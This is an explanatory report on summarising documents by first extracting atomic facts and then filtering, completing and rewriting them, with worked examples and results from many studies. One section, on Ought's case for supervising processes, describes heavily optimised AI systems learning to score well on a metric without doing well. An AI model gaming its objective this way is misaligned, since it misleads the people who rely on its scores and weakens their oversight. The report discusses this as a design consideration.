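# Summarising through a list of atomic facts: how it works, and whether it makes summaries more faithful and easier to audit

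## What is summarising through a list of facts, and why would anyone do it?

Text summarisation means producing a shorter version of a document that keeps its most important information. A large language model, a program that has learned to generate text from very large collections of writing, can read the document and write the summary in a single step, which is called direct generation. In summarising through a list of facts, the model first turns the document into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information and that someone can check separately. The model or a person then corrects and completes the list, and the model writes the summary from it. People who build such systems hope that the summaries will contain fewer errors and that the list will make the remaining errors easier to find.

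### The basic terms

A BBC article used in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) can illustrate most of the vocabulary. It is about Zac Goldsmith, a British politician who had just won the Conservative Party's online vote to choose its candidate for mayor of London.

An extractive summariser picks out important sentences and copies them. From this article it might return "Mr Goldsmith's main rival is likely to be Labour's Sadiq Khan". An abstractive summariser puts the content into new words. One system in the study produced "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election", a sentence that appears nowhere in the article. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) points out that a paraphrase can introduce false information. *FEQA* (2020), which proposes a way of testing summaries with questions,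 reports that factual errors become more frequent as a summary sentence shares fewer words with its source. In tests on retrieved documents, *GenerationPrograms* (2025) found that extractive summaries were the most faithful and that abstractive ones overlapped most with the reference answers. Systems that extracted first and then rewrote kept most of the faithfulness and gained some of the overlap. A fact list is meant to strike a similar compromise, using pieces smaller than a sentence.

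Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports everything in the summary, and a hallucination is content that the source does not support. Maynez and colleagues separate two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents information in the source. "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" is intrinsic because Khan is in the article, but nothing there makes him a former mayor. An extrinsic hallucination adds information that is not in the source, such as the name "Nigel Goldsmith" when no Nigel appears in the article. A hallucination can also be true. One system correctly dated the election to 2016, but the article gave no year, so the date counts as a hallucination under the strict definition.

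Researchers mostly rely on entailment to check faithfulness automatically. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) reproduces guidelines under which a text entails a statement if a person reading the text would typically infer that the statement is most likely true. For example, "Goldsmith won 70% of the votes" entails "Goldsmith won a majority", but not the reverse, because a majority need not be 70%. Maynez and colleagues found that entailment estimates from trained models tracked human judgments of faithfulness better than ROUGE, the standard score based on word overlap with a human-written summary.

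An omission is important source content that is missing from the summary. The Goldsmith article reports that only 9,227 people voted, against 87,884 in Labour's contest, and that some Conservatives wanted an inquiry. A summary without any of this can be faithful and still give readers the wrong impression. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) note in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that omissions are hard to catch because there is no piece of output to inspect. They built 80 pairs of meeting summaries in which one member of each pair lacked a known fact. The best of the existing kinds of checker they tried, a small entailment model, scored 0.64 at telling the two apart, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect checker scores 1. The test was easier than ordinary use because the checker was given the fact to look for. Ordinarily, somebody must first work out what the summary should contain, and listing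 the source's facts is one way to do that.

### From source to summary in four steps

Recent models that generate summaries directly write smoothly but still trail people somewhat on content. In 2020 Maynez and colleagues found hallucinations in more than 70% of the one-sentence summaries they examined, but the systems that wrote them are long obsolete. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Annotators who did not know which summaries were human-written ranked the human summary above the model's 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. On a five-point scale, the human summaries led by 0.17 to 0.51 points on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 led on coherence. The gap on content is not enormous,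 and newer models may have narrowed it.

Direct generation also produces only the summary, so a reader who doubts a sentence has to go back to the whole source. With the four-step method, the reader can inspect the output of every step. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a typical example called FRAME, which summarises meeting transcripts. It divides the stages slightly differently but does the same work.

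The model first extracts facts from the source, wording each one so that it makes sense alone. For example, where the article has only "winning 70%", the model writes "Zac Goldsmith won 70% of the votes in the Conservative primary". In FRAME, each fact is a claim paired with the minimum context a reader needs to interpret it. Deciding what counts as a single fact is harder than it sounds, and the resulting raw list may contain mistakes and gaps.

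The second pass, filtering and completion, compares the raw list with the source, deletes unsupported facts and adds important ones that extraction missed. FRAME uses an LLM judge for this, a language model instructed to grade text or decide whether a statement is supported. Kirstein and colleagues report that about 5% of cases needed any refinement. The corrected list is still far too long to serve as a summary.

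To shorten the list, FRAME labels each fact as a decision, an action item, an insight or context, scores its relevance from 1 to 10, keeps about 40% of the facts and merges those that overlap. It then arranges the remaining facts in an outline. A summary of 250 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) uses about nine main facts, with about twelve more for background. The model then turns the outline into prose and must not add anything beyond the extracted facts. Another LLM judge counts the errors in the draft and returns it for revision if there are too many.

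Some designs give the writer only the selected facts (facts-only writing), and others supply the source as well (facts-plus-source writing). If extraction misses the low turnout in the Goldsmith vote and nobody restores it, a writer with only the facts cannot mention it. Supplying the source lets the writer include the turnout, but then part of the summary comes from outside the list.

### What people claim for the method

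People claim that fact lists produce better summaries than direct generation, above all more faithful ones, and that they make summaries easier to audit. These two claims are easy to confuse. Auditing also involves two separate questions: whether the list shows how the summary was actually produced, and whether readers catch more errors when they have the facts and evidence in front of them. Each of these three things could be true without the others.

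A system can make summaries easier to audit without making them better. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) describes CAMS, which summarises several news articles at once. When its model extracts a claim, it must also copy the words in the article that back the claim. Ordinary matching code then looks for those words in the article, stores their position and discards any claim whose quotation it cannot find. Each sentence of the summary must end with the identifiers of the claims it is based on, and the system drops sentences that lack valid ones. A reader can therefore trace every sentence to a particular passage, however badly the language models perform. Guan guarantees only this traceability and treats faithfulness as an aim, because the passage may not support the sentence. The model may have misread the article during extraction, or replaced a pronoun with the wrong name.

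Guan also tested whether choosing the sources before writing makes citations more accurate. A variant of CAMS used the same claims and writing model but looked for citations only after writing. Citation precision, which measures how well the cited passages support the summary, was 79% for the variant and 84% for the full system, a difference Guan considers small. The clearer difference was that 11% of the variant's sentences had no citation. Choosing sources first therefore guaranteed every sentence a citation but improved accuracy only slightly. CAMS costs about eight times as much as a single direct call, and Guan recommends it for legal, medical and similar work in which people actually check summaries.

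A 2023 paper from Anthropic, *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning*, tested a similar approach in question answering, in which models split a question into simpler subquestions and answered those in separate contexts. The stated reasoning became a more faithful account of how the model reached its answer, but performance only sometimes approached that of ordinary step-by-step reasoning. This kind of faithfulness, which concerns whether the stated steps determined the output, is better called explanation faithfulness to distinguish it from faithfulness to a source.

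The method could also improve summaries without making them easier to audit. A company could run all four steps and then delete the list. It could also keep the list but give the writer the source as well, so that nobody can tell which of the two a sentence came from. The first well-known attempt to use extracted facts to make summaries more faithful gave the writer both the facts and the source.

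### Relation triples beside the source sentence

Cao, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Faithful to the Original*, studied a small version of the problem, turning the first sentence of a news story into a headline. They found that nearly 30% of the headlines from a leading neural system contained made-up facts. One source sentence reported that the repatriation of Bosnian Muslims had been postponed after the UN refugee agency pulled out of a scheme to return refugees. The system wrote "bosnian moslems postponed", attaching the verb to the people because they were closer to it in the sentence than "repatriation" was. It also wrote that the agency had pulled out of Bosnia, rather than out of the scheme.

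Their remedy was to extract the facts first. Existing software pulled out relation triples of subject, predicate and object, such as (repatriation; was postponed; friday). It found none in about 15% of sentences, so the researchers added shorter pairs from a grammatical parser and merged the words into small sentences that they called fact descriptions. One network then encoded the source sentence and a second encoded the fact descriptions. Before producing each word of the headline, the system blended the two:

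c = g · c_source + (1 − g) · c_facts

Here c_source and c_facts are lists of numbers that represent the relevant parts of each input, and g is a set of weights between 0 and 1 that another small network computes for each word.

Cao and colleagues checked the headlines for 100 test sentences themselves. Fake headlines fell from 27 to 6 and faithful ones rose from 68 to 87; the rest were too incomplete to judge. The effect is large, but the sample was small and contained only single sentences, and the comparison was with an outdated kind of network.

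The facts were not enough on their own, so the researchers kept the source sentence as an input. The fact descriptions were empty for 4% of sentences and shorter than the headline for 20%, and on average they lacked one key word from the source. The weight on the source, g, averaged 0.415, so the system favoured the facts somewhat. Among the 100 cases where it relied most on the source, ten had no fact descriptions and nearly 60 had descriptions containing a placeholder for an unknown word. Training had produced a system that fell back on the source when the facts were poor. This is sensible for accuracy, but it leaves an auditor with two blended inputs and no record of which one supplied a given word.

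### Ought's case for supervising steps

Ought, which developed the AI research assistant Elicit, arrived at pipelines of readable steps by a different route. Its *Factored Cognition* starts with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a hard question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, each of whom can delegate in turn. How much could the group work out if no member ever saw the whole problem? Factored cognition is the general name for breaking reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks.

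In April 2022, Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* turned the idea into an argument about how to build AI. It describes a spectrum from outcome-based systems, which developers optimise as a whole according to their final results, to process-based systems, which are made of steps that people can understand and supervise one by one. Ought gives two reasons to prefer process-based systems. First, some of the most important tasks, such as long-range forecasting and policy advice, do not produce results in time to learn from them, so people can only judge whether the reasoning was sound. Second, a system that developers optimise hard for some measure of success will eventually find ways to score well without doing well, which Ought thinks could be catastrophic with very capable systems.

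Readable labels are not enough for this. Ought gives the example of MuZero, a program that plays chess and Go at expert level. One component looks like a model of the world, but training tunes all the components together for the final reward, so that component need not represent anything a person would recognise. The same could happen to a fact list if a developer trained the extracting and writing models together using only the score of the finished summary.

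*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) puts Ought's approach into practice. A developer splits a task into a few steps, runs them on examples with known answers, and scores the results. The developer then looks through the record of each step to find where the failures began, and improves that step, often by splitting it further. The cycle repeats until performance is good enough or the budget runs out.

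One of their tasks was to decide whether a medical trial had used a placebo and, if so, to describe it. The starting pipeline picked the most relevant paragraph of the paper and answered from that. It correctly classified 71% of trials and described 25% of placebos. The records showed that all 14 misclassified trials had used a placebo and that the selection step had missed the passage that stated this most clearly. So the team had the model examine every paragraph and combined the answers. For the descriptions, the new pipeline used several top-ranked paragraphs instead of one. Accuracy rose to 98% for classification and 65% for description.

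These numbers need some care because the description test had only 20 items, and a simple keyword search reached 94% on classification (though just 10% on description). Reppert and colleagues also say that their decompositions helped mostly by making better use of long documents, and their model could handle only about 4,000 tokens. Current models take in far more, so this benefit has probably shrunk. Decomposition still makes it possible to locate a failure. It also remains true, as they point out, that if one call writes out the reasoning and a separate call must answer from that reasoning alone, the reasoning certainly helped produce the answer. Facts-only writing meets this condition, but the blended inputs of Cao and colleagues did not.

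Ought concedes the main objection, that "you could almost always do better through end-to-end training", at least on any single metric. It also acknowledges that end-to-end systems had already displaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. Reppert and colleagues expected outcome-based training to perform better unless somebody built much better tools for the alternative. One reader who replied to Ought doubted that developers would resist the pressure to optimise for results, even if they began with readable steps. Another questioned whether complicated modular systems are easier to understand, since the failures of a system with one known objective may be easier to predict than those of thousands of lines of hand-written procedure.

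Ought's argument is also harder to make for summarisation than for forecasting. Reppert and colleagues themselves list summarisation among the tasks where feedback on results works well, because people can easily tell good outputs from bad ones. That seems right for a page of news, but much less so for a 300-page contract, where a reader has to know the whole document to spot an omission. If end-to-end training works better for summarisation too, direct generation should catch up with fact lists on faithfulness wherever it now trails them, and auditing alone would have to justify the extra work of making a list.

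## What counts as one fact, and how are facts taken from a source?

Anyone who turns a text into a list of facts has to decide how much to put into each one, and that choice affects what can reach the summary. Take this invented news item:

> The council voted 7-2 on 3 March to close the Elm Street library in June unless a donor is found. Councillor Ray said closure would save £180,000 a year; the head librarian disputed the figure. A petition against closure had 2,400 signatures.

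A correct list could contain six facts:

1. On 3 March, the council voted to close the Elm Street library unless a donor is found.
2. The council's vote to close the Elm Street library was 7-2.
3. Under the council's decision, the Elm Street library will close in June unless a donor is found.
4. Councillor Ray said that closing the Elm Street library would save £180,000 a year.
5. The head librarian disputed Ray's figure of £180,000 a year.
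6. A petition against closing the Elm Street library had 2,400 signatures.

Each line makes sense to someone who has not read the item. The donor condition appears twice because both the decision and the June date depend on it. Fact 4 is attributed to Ray because the source does not establish that closure would save anything. A total other than six would also be defensible. For example, the date of the vote could be a separate fact, or the 7-2 count could be part of fact 1.

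### The units in use

Researchers agree on the general idea of an atomic fact but not on its size. *AtomMem* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that stores facts from long conversations so that a chatbot can remember them, defines an atomic fact as a minimal, self-contained unit that expresses a single coherent proposition. Prompts interpret "minimal" differently. The one for hospital notes in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) requires claims that cannot be divided further. The one in *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026), a paper on scoring answers based on retrieved documents, asks for facts that are "granular but not oversegmented", and keeps several objects in one fact if they share a subject and verb. A sentence about a footballer who won two trophies therefore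 contains two facts under the hospital rule and one under the other, so a count of extracted facts means little unless you know which rule was used.

The differences are larger between formats. Here is what the council sentence might look like in each of the main ones:

| Unit | Possible result | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Relation triple | (council; voted to close; Elm Street library) | The count, both dates and the condition, unless they get triples of their own |
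| Atomic facts | "The council voted to close the Elm Street library." "The vote was 7-2." | The condition, and the links between the facts |
| Molecular fact | "On 3 March, the council voted to close the Elm Street library unless a donor is found." | Context from elsewhere in the document |
| Statement-context pair | Statement: "The council voted to close the Elm Street library." Context: "Closure is due in June unless a donor is found." | The condition, if a later step passes on only the statement |
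| Verbatim span | "close the Elm Street library in June unless a donor is found" | Who decided this, and when |
| Question-answer nugget | "When will the library close?" "In June, unless a donor is found." | Anything that nobody asked about |

Cao and colleagues used relation triples for headlines, and *RTSUM* (Cho, Jang and colleagues, 2023) uses them to summarise whole documents. It picks the three most important triples in a document and has a language model join them into sentences. In one example, extraction software split a sentence of television news into two triples. The first, (Hugh Laurie; joins; the cast), leaves out what the cast is for. The second has Julia Louis-Dreyfus as its subject and "now the president of the United States on HBO's hit comedy" as its object. It keeps its context only because the object contains that whole phrase, and without the last four words it would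 be false. Cho and colleagues also saw that a model trained to rebuild sentences from incomplete triples could learn to invent the missing parts, so they removed training examples in which the triples lacked a noun or verb from the original sentence.

One remedy is to attach labelled details to the triple. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments. Plain triples spread this over three statements, two of which have the awkward subject "France's population of 64.5 million". A full sentence keeps everything together, but one wrong detail, such as the year, makes the whole claim wrong. TriQua stores the population as the main triple and adds the year and the exclusion as qualifiers, so a checker can reject one detail and keep the rest. In the council sentence, the 7-2 count and the date of 3 March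 would be qualifiers of the vote. June and the donor belong to the closure, which would need its own triple because TriQua's qualifiers can modify only the main one.

The choice between these formats made little difference when Liu and colleagues used them to score 157 short biographies. With their main model, plain triples, full sentences and TriQua all gave scores that correlated with human ratings at 0.88 or 0.89. But biographies are probably an easy case, since they consist mostly of simple statements about dates, places and jobs.

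Other material fits triples badly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, extracted more than 300 million facts from Wikipedia to generate training text for language models. They store each fact in three slots for convenience, but a slot can hold a whole clause. One fact is that Edzard Ernst wrote that there did not appear to be published evidence that a therapy called zero balancing works. Losing either the attribution or the negation would change the meaning. Another fact is mainly a causal link, giving the reasons somebody trained in mainland China rather than Hong Kong. The researchers also tried restricting the extractor to conventional triples. A model trained on the resulting text correctly answered 25.1% of the questions in PopQA, a factual quiz, compared with 29.8% for a model trained for the same amount on the looser format. This suggests, though only indirectly, that strict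 triples lose usable information.

Facts written as short sentences have more room for context but can still lose it. Kriman (2024), in *Measuring Text Summarization Factuality Using Atomic Facts Entailment Metrics*, gives the example of a news report in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) initially reported a pressurisation problem on a flight and said it would investigate, then issued a statement that did not mention pressurisation. Kriman's list includes "The FAA said it would investigate", which leaves out what the agency would investigate. The fact about the first report leaves out "initially", so although every fact in the list is true, it is harder to see that the agency might have changed its account.

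Molecular facts are meant to prevent this by adding the details a reader needs from the immediate surroundings, while the statement-context pairs in FRAME can draw context from anywhere in the meeting. Kirstein and colleagues ran FRAME with each format on the same meetings, using GPT-4o for both, and had an LLM judge rate the errors on a scale up to 5. With statement-context pairs, the median scores were 1 for hallucination and 1 for omission. With molecular facts, they were 4.5 and 4, which is worse than the 3 on both that GPT-4o scored when it generated summaries directly, without the pipeline. I don't expect a gap this large for every kind of source, because people in meetings constantly refer to things said much earlier.

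An extraction prompt can deliberately exclude tentative statements. The FRAME prompt uses examples to teach the model to discard remarks such as "Maybe we should...", along with fillers like "Mm-hmm". This keeps the list short, but the summary can no longer report that somebody suggested an idea. The hospital prompt in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* instead accepts hypotheses as claims, which makes sense in medicine, where a suspected diagnosis can matter as much as a confirmed one.

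A model that copies verbatim spans from the source cannot distort them by rewording. It can still cut a quotation too short, and a span such as "the head librarian disputed the figure" does not identify the figure. Most systems therefore use spans as evidence for a fact rather than as the fact itself.

Nuggets come from information retrieval. *FreshStack* (Thakur, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from programmers' questions, defines a nugget as a core concept or atomic fact essential to an answer. Its nuggets are statements, while other systems store a question with its answer. In both cases, the question determines which facts are worth recording. FreshStack has only three or four nuggets per question, far fewer than a full fact list would contain. The drawback for summarising is that somebody has to think of the right questions. If nobody asks about public opposition to the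 closure, the list will omit the petition.

### From the text to a raw list

A model can read the library item all at once, but developers usually split longer sources first. Kirstein and colleagues had to split their meeting transcripts because their model could return only about 4,000 tokens at a time, and the facts from some meetings exceeded that. They cut between speakers' turns where possible and gave the model the previous chunk along with the current one. TriQua handles long documents similarly, cutting at paragraph breaks where possible. One previous chunk is not always enough; for example, if the librarian disputed "the figure" ten pages after Ray gave it, the two chunks would contain neither the amount nor Ray's name.

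The prompt then defines a fact, forbids outside knowledge and specifies what to leave out. Yao and colleagues instruct the model to skip greetings and repetition, avoid speculation and attribute subjective content to the person who expressed it. The last instruction would keep Ray's claim attributed to Ray. Other instructions suit a particular purpose and may do harm when used for another. Wang and colleagues, for example, wanted facts that would make good quiz questions, so their prompt for numbers tells the model to skip approximate figures. If the news item had given the number of signatures on the petition as "about 2,400", a model following that prompt would have left it out.

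Decontextualisation comes next, unless the extraction prompt already covers it. In an example from Yao and colleagues, Emma tells a friend, "I got an A on my first psychology exam last Friday". The extracted fact names Emma and places the exam on the Friday before 17 May 2023. The model has to take her name from the speaker label and the date from the time of the message. In the library item, the model has to replace "the figure" with Ray's £180,000 a year and specify which closure the petition opposed.

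The pipeline in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) extracts facts from the conclusions of medical reviews. It splits each conclusion into sentences, breaks the sentences into facts and resolves references such as pronouns. A separate step then restores missing comparisons and conditions, because "the drug reduced pain" means little without the treatment it was compared with. The same step could restore the donor condition in the library list. Finally, the pipeline removes irrelevant and repeated facts. Using a strong model for the early steps and a cheaper one for the rest cut the cost from $0.35 to $0.13 per conclusion.

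Adding context to facts can also introduce errors. Three annotators compared 150 of FRAME's facts with the transcripts and found two whose context went beyond what anybody had said. In one, the model had added its own interpretation of a remark. A fixed format can also lead a model to add details that aren't in the source. The hospital prompt requires a full date, including the year, on every claim. Hospital notes normally have dates, but the library item never gives a year, so a model following the rule would have to find one elsewhere or make it up.

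Splitting a text and adding context both produce duplicates. Kirstein and colleagues merge contexts that are at least 70% similar by a simple measure of shared characters and words. This takes little compute, but two statements can share most of their words and still disagree, as "Ray said closure would save £180,000" and "The librarian denied closure would save £180,000" do. Yao and colleagues instead have a model compare each new fact with similar stored ones, save only what is new and revise an old fact if the two conflict. That suits a chatbot's memory, where a user's new address should replace the old one. In a summary, though, the conflict itself may be important, and resolving the disagreement between Ray and the librarian would remove something the source reports.

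The last step is to record where each fact came from. *FARCA* (2026), which describes a way of training models with feedback on individual facts, pairs every fact with the shortest distinctive piece of text that expresses it, copied exactly. Ordinary software can then locate the text, as it does in Guan's CAMS. However, a short span may not support everything in a decontextualised fact. Fact 6 in the library list says which library the petition was about, but the sentence about the petition does not, so a reader checking that sentence alone would find the fact only partly supported. The record should also include the first sentence. Kriman points out that some facts follow only from several sentences together. He had planned to automate extraction but found it so difficult that he identified the facts by hand.

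### Why long texts and tables lose facts

Tables and lists contain a lot of information in few words. They supplied about 45% of the facts extracted from the Wikipedia articles that Wang and colleagues processed, compared with 35% from prose; the rest were mostly dates and quantities. A table row makes sense only with its column headings and the page title, and each cell may be a separate fact. A model that lists facts after a single reading of the page can easily report that a person won an award several times but leave out the years.

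To avoid this, the researchers use separate prompts for tables, lists, numbers and prose. The table prompt tells the model to process every row, explicitly including the last rows of long tables. It also asks for some facts in both directions, such as which actor played a character and which character an actor played. Having both versions is useful for writing quiz questions, but the second is a duplicate in a list meant for a summary.

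Long, dense texts are difficult even without tables, because a model has to choose what to mention. Wang and colleagues examined 200 facts that were missing from text a model had written directly from the articles. The model often left out minor people and places and individual table rows, and it reduced exact dates to years. They also found that when a model rewrote articles in several styles, about 82% of the source facts survived in articles with fewer than 20 facts, but only 61% in articles with 100 or more. These figures are for rewriting rather than extraction, but a model extracting facts in a single call has to make much the same choices.

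FRAME may have a similar problem. It extracted an average of 103 facts per meeting, with a standard deviation of only 4.6. The meetings varied far more in length. In one dataset, they averaged about 7,300 words, with a standard deviation of about 4,200. Longer meetings should usually contain more facts. Kirstein and colleagues do not discuss the small variation in fact counts, but the model may tend to stop at around 100 facts, in which case the longest meetings would lose the most facts.

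### How accurate extraction is

Three studies had people check extracted facts against the text, although they measured somewhat different things:

| Study | Text | Checked by | Facts supported by the text | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 500 Wikipedia articles | The researchers | 94.1% | 87.6% of the facts in the articles |
| Jung and colleagues | 200 sentences from medical conclusions | Two doctors | 96.4% | 98.0% of sentences rated comprehensive |
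| Thakur and colleagues | 60 programming questions with answers | One machine-learning researcher | 96.4% | 96.6% of the key points |

The Wikipedia study is the most relevant to summarising because the extractor had to find facts throughout whole articles. If its rates held for a list of 100 facts, about six would be wrong and about another 13 would be missing. The extractor recovered 82.4% of the facts in tables and lists with the special prompts for them, compared with 48.7% in a single pass with one general prompt.

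Those numbers could understate or overstate how well extraction works in other uses. The extractor was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model, and the strongest current models would probably do better. But the researchers checked their own system, and Wikipedia labels its sections and tables unusually clearly. Its articles are also short, with a median of 612 tokens, or about a page. Wang and colleagues did not test legal or scientific documents, and a long contract would give the model many more chances to miss something.

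The doctors in the medical study judged 469 facts, each alongside its original sentence and paragraph. They rated 96.0% of the facts complete enough to stand alone and 90.5% of the sentences free of redundant facts. Their agreement ranged from moderate to very high, depending on the question. Coverage, which measures whether the facts captured what was in a given sentence, was an impressive 98.0%. This is only weak evidence about whether a model would find an important sentence late in a long document.

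In the programming study, Thakur and colleagues also report a "precision" of 90.1%, but this figure counts minor and repeated nuggets as errors even when they are true. In almost half of these cases, the nugget at fault was the last in the list, which suggests that GPT-4o tends to pad its lists.

Extractors can also be judged by how useful their facts are. Yao and colleagues gave the same question-answering system facts from four extractors and had an LLM judge grade the answers. On questions that required several facts, simple rules for filtering and splitting sentences scored 43 out of 100. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, scored 51 with a prompt alone, and GPT-4o scored 54. The small model reached 56 after training on 4,352 examples that GPT-4o had drafted and people had corrected. Most of the improvement over the rules came from using a language model at all, and training on the corrected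 examples then made up for the small model's size.

### A faulty first list

Even a good extractor makes mistakes, and a weaker one might return this list for the library item:

1. On 3 March, the council voted to close the Elm Street library.
2. The council's vote to close the Elm Street library was 7-2.
3. The Elm Street library will close in June.
4. Closing the Elm Street library will save £180,000 a year.
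5. The head librarian disputed the figure of £180,000 a year.

Facts 1 and 3 leave out the donor condition. Fact 1 is literally true, because the council did vote for closure, but it implies that the decision was final. Fact 3 presents a conditional plan as certain, which the source does not support. Fact 4 presents Ray's estimate as established, and fact 5 leaves out whose figure the librarian disputed.

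Liu and colleagues list the errors that earlier researchers found when models split text into facts: missing context, ambiguity, splitting too far and altered meaning. The lost condition is a case of missing context, and the treatment of Ray's claim alters the meaning. A reader could find both problems by comparing these five lines with the source. But checking the lines one by one would not reveal that the petition is missing.

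## How is the list filtered, corrected and completed?

A raw list needs three kinds of repair. A model or a person has to remove or correct facts that the source does not support, add important facts that extraction missed, and drop facts that are trivial or repeated. Here is what a careful entailment check should conclude about the faulty list for the library item, and what each line needs:

| Fact in the list | Does the source entail it? | Repair |
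|---|---|---|
| 1. On 3 March, the council voted to close the Elm Street library. | Yes, because the council did vote for this | Add "unless a donor is found" |
| 2. The council's vote to close the Elm Street library was 7-2. | Yes | None |
| 3. The Elm Street library will close in June. | No, because a donor could prevent it | Add "unless a donor is found" |
| 4. Closing the Elm Street library will save £180,000 a year. | No, because the source only reports that Ray said so | Attribute the claim to Ray |
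| 5. The head librarian disputed the figure of £180,000 a year. | Yes | Add that the figure was Ray's |
| (The petition is missing.) | There is no statement to check | Add the fact |

The check catches only two of the five problems, because facts 1 and 5 are incomplete but true, and the petition is not on the list.

A careless check might pass facts 3 and 4 as well. The item contains the words "close the Elm Street library in June" and "closure would save £180,000 a year", so a model that relies too much on matching words would find support for both. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an LLM judge making this kind of mistake. The judge gave full marks to a summary of scenes from *The Lord of the Rings* that got all the names right but said Sauron was pursuing Gandalf, when he was pursuing Frodo. The paper's remedy is to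 check each fact against both the most relevant scene and a graph of how the characters are related.

### Deleting, correcting or blurring a fact

The simplest response to a failed check is to delete the fact. In the library list, this would remove facts 3 and 4 and leave three true statements. A reader would then learn that the librarian disputed a figure, but not what the figure measured or when the library might close. Correcting a fact is better when the source contains the right version, as it does for both of these.

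FRAME uses four checks, each with its own repair. Its LLM judge deletes unsupported claims, adds missing information, rewrites the context of any fact that is unclear on its own, and cuts details that a fact does not need. In the library list, the clarity check should identify Ray as the source of the disputed figure. The judge would delete facts 3 and 4, and the completeness check would have to restore them in their correct form.

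These checks made eight changes in the sample of 150 facts, and Kirstein and colleagues' annotators considered only one of them unnecessary. The checks also caught both of the facts whose context went beyond the transcript. They worked well, but GPT-4o is a strong model and had left little to correct. Checking cost about $0.07 per meeting, slightly more than extraction, and removing the step made no measurable difference to the summaries.

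A system can also make a doubtful fact less specific. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) develops this method for text that models write from memory. The model splits its answer into atomic facts and states how confident it is in each one. For every fact below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of vaguer versions and rates its confidence in those too. "Amelia Earhart was born on July 24, 1897" might become "born in July 1897" and then "born in 1897". The system keeps the most specific version that meets the threshold, deletes the fact if none does, and rewrites the remaining facts as continuous text.

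The researchers compared blurring doubtful facts with deleting them, using five models that included GPT-5.2. They averaged the error rate across different amounts of retained information. Compared with deletion, blurring reduced this rate by an average of 21% for biographies and 13% for answers to open questions. For GPT-5.2's biographies, the reduction was 36%.

Goren and colleagues did not test their method on summaries, where the model can usually look up the correct detail instead of making it vaguer. The method would be more useful when the source is unclear, for example when a transcript garbles a number. A vaguer statement also isn't always safer. "Closing the library would save money" is less specific than fact 4, but the source doesn't establish that either, since the librarian may dispute that there would be any saving. Fact 4 should therefore attribute the claim to Ray.

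### Looking for what is missing

Adding facts is the hardest of the three repairs. A checker can verify a listed fact by finding the passages about it and deciding whether they support it, but to find an omission it has to search the whole source, decide what is important, and compare each important point with the list. In the tests by Karkehabadi and colleagues, even existing checkers that were given the fact to look for did only modestly better than guessing.

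Omissions are also harder to measure. Kirstein and colleagues examined 150 facts, all from FRAME's lists, so their results cannot show how many facts the lists lacked. If GPT-4o does tend to stop at around 100 facts, asking the same model whether anything is missing may not be enough to complete the list.

Narrowing the search can improve it. A model can check the source section by section for important content that has no match in the list. It can also extract facts again with a different prompt. A second pass with special prompts for tables and lists, like those of Wang and colleagues, would probably find many facts that a general first pass had missed. Repeating the original prompt would be less promising, because the model is likely to miss many of the same things.

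Another approach starts from gaps in the items already on the list. *Don't Scroll Back* (Min and Song, 2026) applies this to summaries of the latest part of a long conversation, which often depend on something said much earlier. A small model first picks out important remarks that do not make sense alone. The missing piece may be what a word refers to, a property of a person or thing, or the reason for a decision. For each gap, the model writes a search query that describes the missing evidence without guessing the answer. The system then searches the earlier conversation by keywords and by similarity of meaning, and keeps the turns that best match the query. It selects from each gap's results in rotation, so that one difficult gap cannot use up all the available space.

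Min and Song report that, in conversations of up to 160,000 tokens, their method recovered more of the necessary evidence than memory systems based on recent messages, running summaries or ordinary search. Ordinary search tends to return passages that repeat the latest messages. Their method would work well for fact 5 in the library list, where "the figure" refers to an earlier statement. But it could not find the petition from the other facts, because they contain no sign of one. Finding it would require searching the source.

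### Choosing and merging facts

FRAME shortens the completed list by having an LLM judge score each fact's relevance from 1 to 10. Decisions get 9 or 10, key insights 7 or 8, supporting context 4 to 6, and minor background 1 to 3. Facts that score at least 8 become the main points of the outline, those that score 6 or 7 supply background, and FRAME drops the rest.

Kirstein and colleagues tested a looser and a stricter cut-off, and each raised the LLM judge's median score for omission from 1 to 4, where higher is worse. The researchers think the strict cut-off removed facts that connected the main points, leaving a fragmented summary. The strict cut-off also raised the score for hallucination from 1 to 3, perhaps because the writing model filled the gaps itself. The loose cut-off raised the score for repetition from 1 to 4, and since the summary has a target length of 250 tokens, minor facts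 probably crowded out important ones.

These results suggest that filtering can do as much damage as poor extraction. In the library item, a judge might well class the petition as supporting context and score it 4 or 5. FRAME would then discard this fact, which the completeness check had just recovered. A cut-off suited to a two-hour meeting makes little sense for a list of six facts.

Relevance also depends on who will read the summary. Kirstein and colleagues therefore offer an optional step, SCOPE, in which the model answers nine questions about the reader's background, goals and gaps in knowledge before it selects facts. Five annotators ranked summaries for 20 combinations of a meeting and a reader. Summaries made with SCOPE had the best median rank, ahead of those from a model told to play the reader's role and a model told only to write for that reader. But the annotators gave all three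 methods the same median score for how well the summaries prioritised information.

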